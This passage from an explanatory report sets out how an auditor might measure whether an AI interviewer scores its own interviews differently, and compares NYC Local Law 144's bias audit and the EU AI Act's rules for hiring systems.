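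The result also needs a margin of error. Suppose the gap between the two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 12 points across interviews. With 100 candidates per questioner, the standard error of the conflict effect is √(12²/100 + 12²/100) = 1.7, so the data would be compatible with a true effect of about 1.7 to 8.3 points. With 25 candidates per questioner, the range would include zero.

The 5 points are the sum of what A adds to the scores of its own interviews and what B adds to the scores of its own. The formula cannot separate the two effects, so each could be adding 2.5 points, or A could be adding 8 while B takes away 3.

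A positive effect can appear even when the judge is right. System A may score its own interviews higher because it asked for exactly the evidence it needed and understands the answers better. To check whether the higher scores are accurate, the auditor needs an outside measure of ability, such as a work sample that neither system has seen.

If A is attached to its first impressions, it will overrate candidates who started well and underrate those who started badly. These errors may cancel out in an average, so the auditor should calculate the effect separately for each group.

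The effect may also arise because a model gives higher scores to the kind of answer its own questions tend to produce, rather than because it conducted the interview. Having A judge its interviews a second time in a fresh conversation would help separate these explanations, because any difference between A's two scores must come from what it carried over from the interview.

Finally, the formula cancels out any effect of the questioning that is the same for both judges. If A asks leading questions because it expects to judge, and the answers mislead both judges equally, the formula gives a conflict effect of zero. To detect this kind of effect, the auditor needs another experiment, which tells the questioner at random either that it will judge the candidate or that somebody else will.

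### What hiring law requires

None of these audits is a named requirement in New York City or the EU, the two places with the best-known rules for AI in hiring. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. As the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains, the audit must be no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool, and the employer must publish information about it. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then an impact ratio:

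impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a system selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. The ratio shows a gap, but the gap could come from the questions, the scoring or the candidates. If the system selects 40 of each, the ratio is 1, even if the women had to answer twice as many follow-up questions to be selected. The ratio also would not detect a questioner that pressed some people harder for reasons unrelated to sex or race.

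According to the National Law Review, the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the main or only factor in the hiring decision. An AI that asks the interview questions but leaves the scoring to a recruiter may therefore not have to be audited, even though its questions determine what the recruiter hears.

The law also requires employers to tell candidates about the tool and the qualifications it will assess, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*. This gives every candidate the general criteria in advance, as Goergen and colleagues recommend.

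The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may be changing, since WilmerHale expects the responsible department to become more aggressive in general (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. The rules for these systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The standard on quality management has since appeared, and the rest are still in development. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment's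 main effect was delay.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment did not change the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, so candidates in the EU should already know when an AI is interviewing them.

These European duties are broad enough to cover unequal questioning, and a developer could look for it as part of risk management. But they do not require developers to count follow-ups or test with different questions, so a developer could examine only the scores and miss the problem. The unfinished standards may settle how much testing is enough. New York requires an audit to include at least the impact ratio, so an auditor can already add the number of follow-ups each group received.
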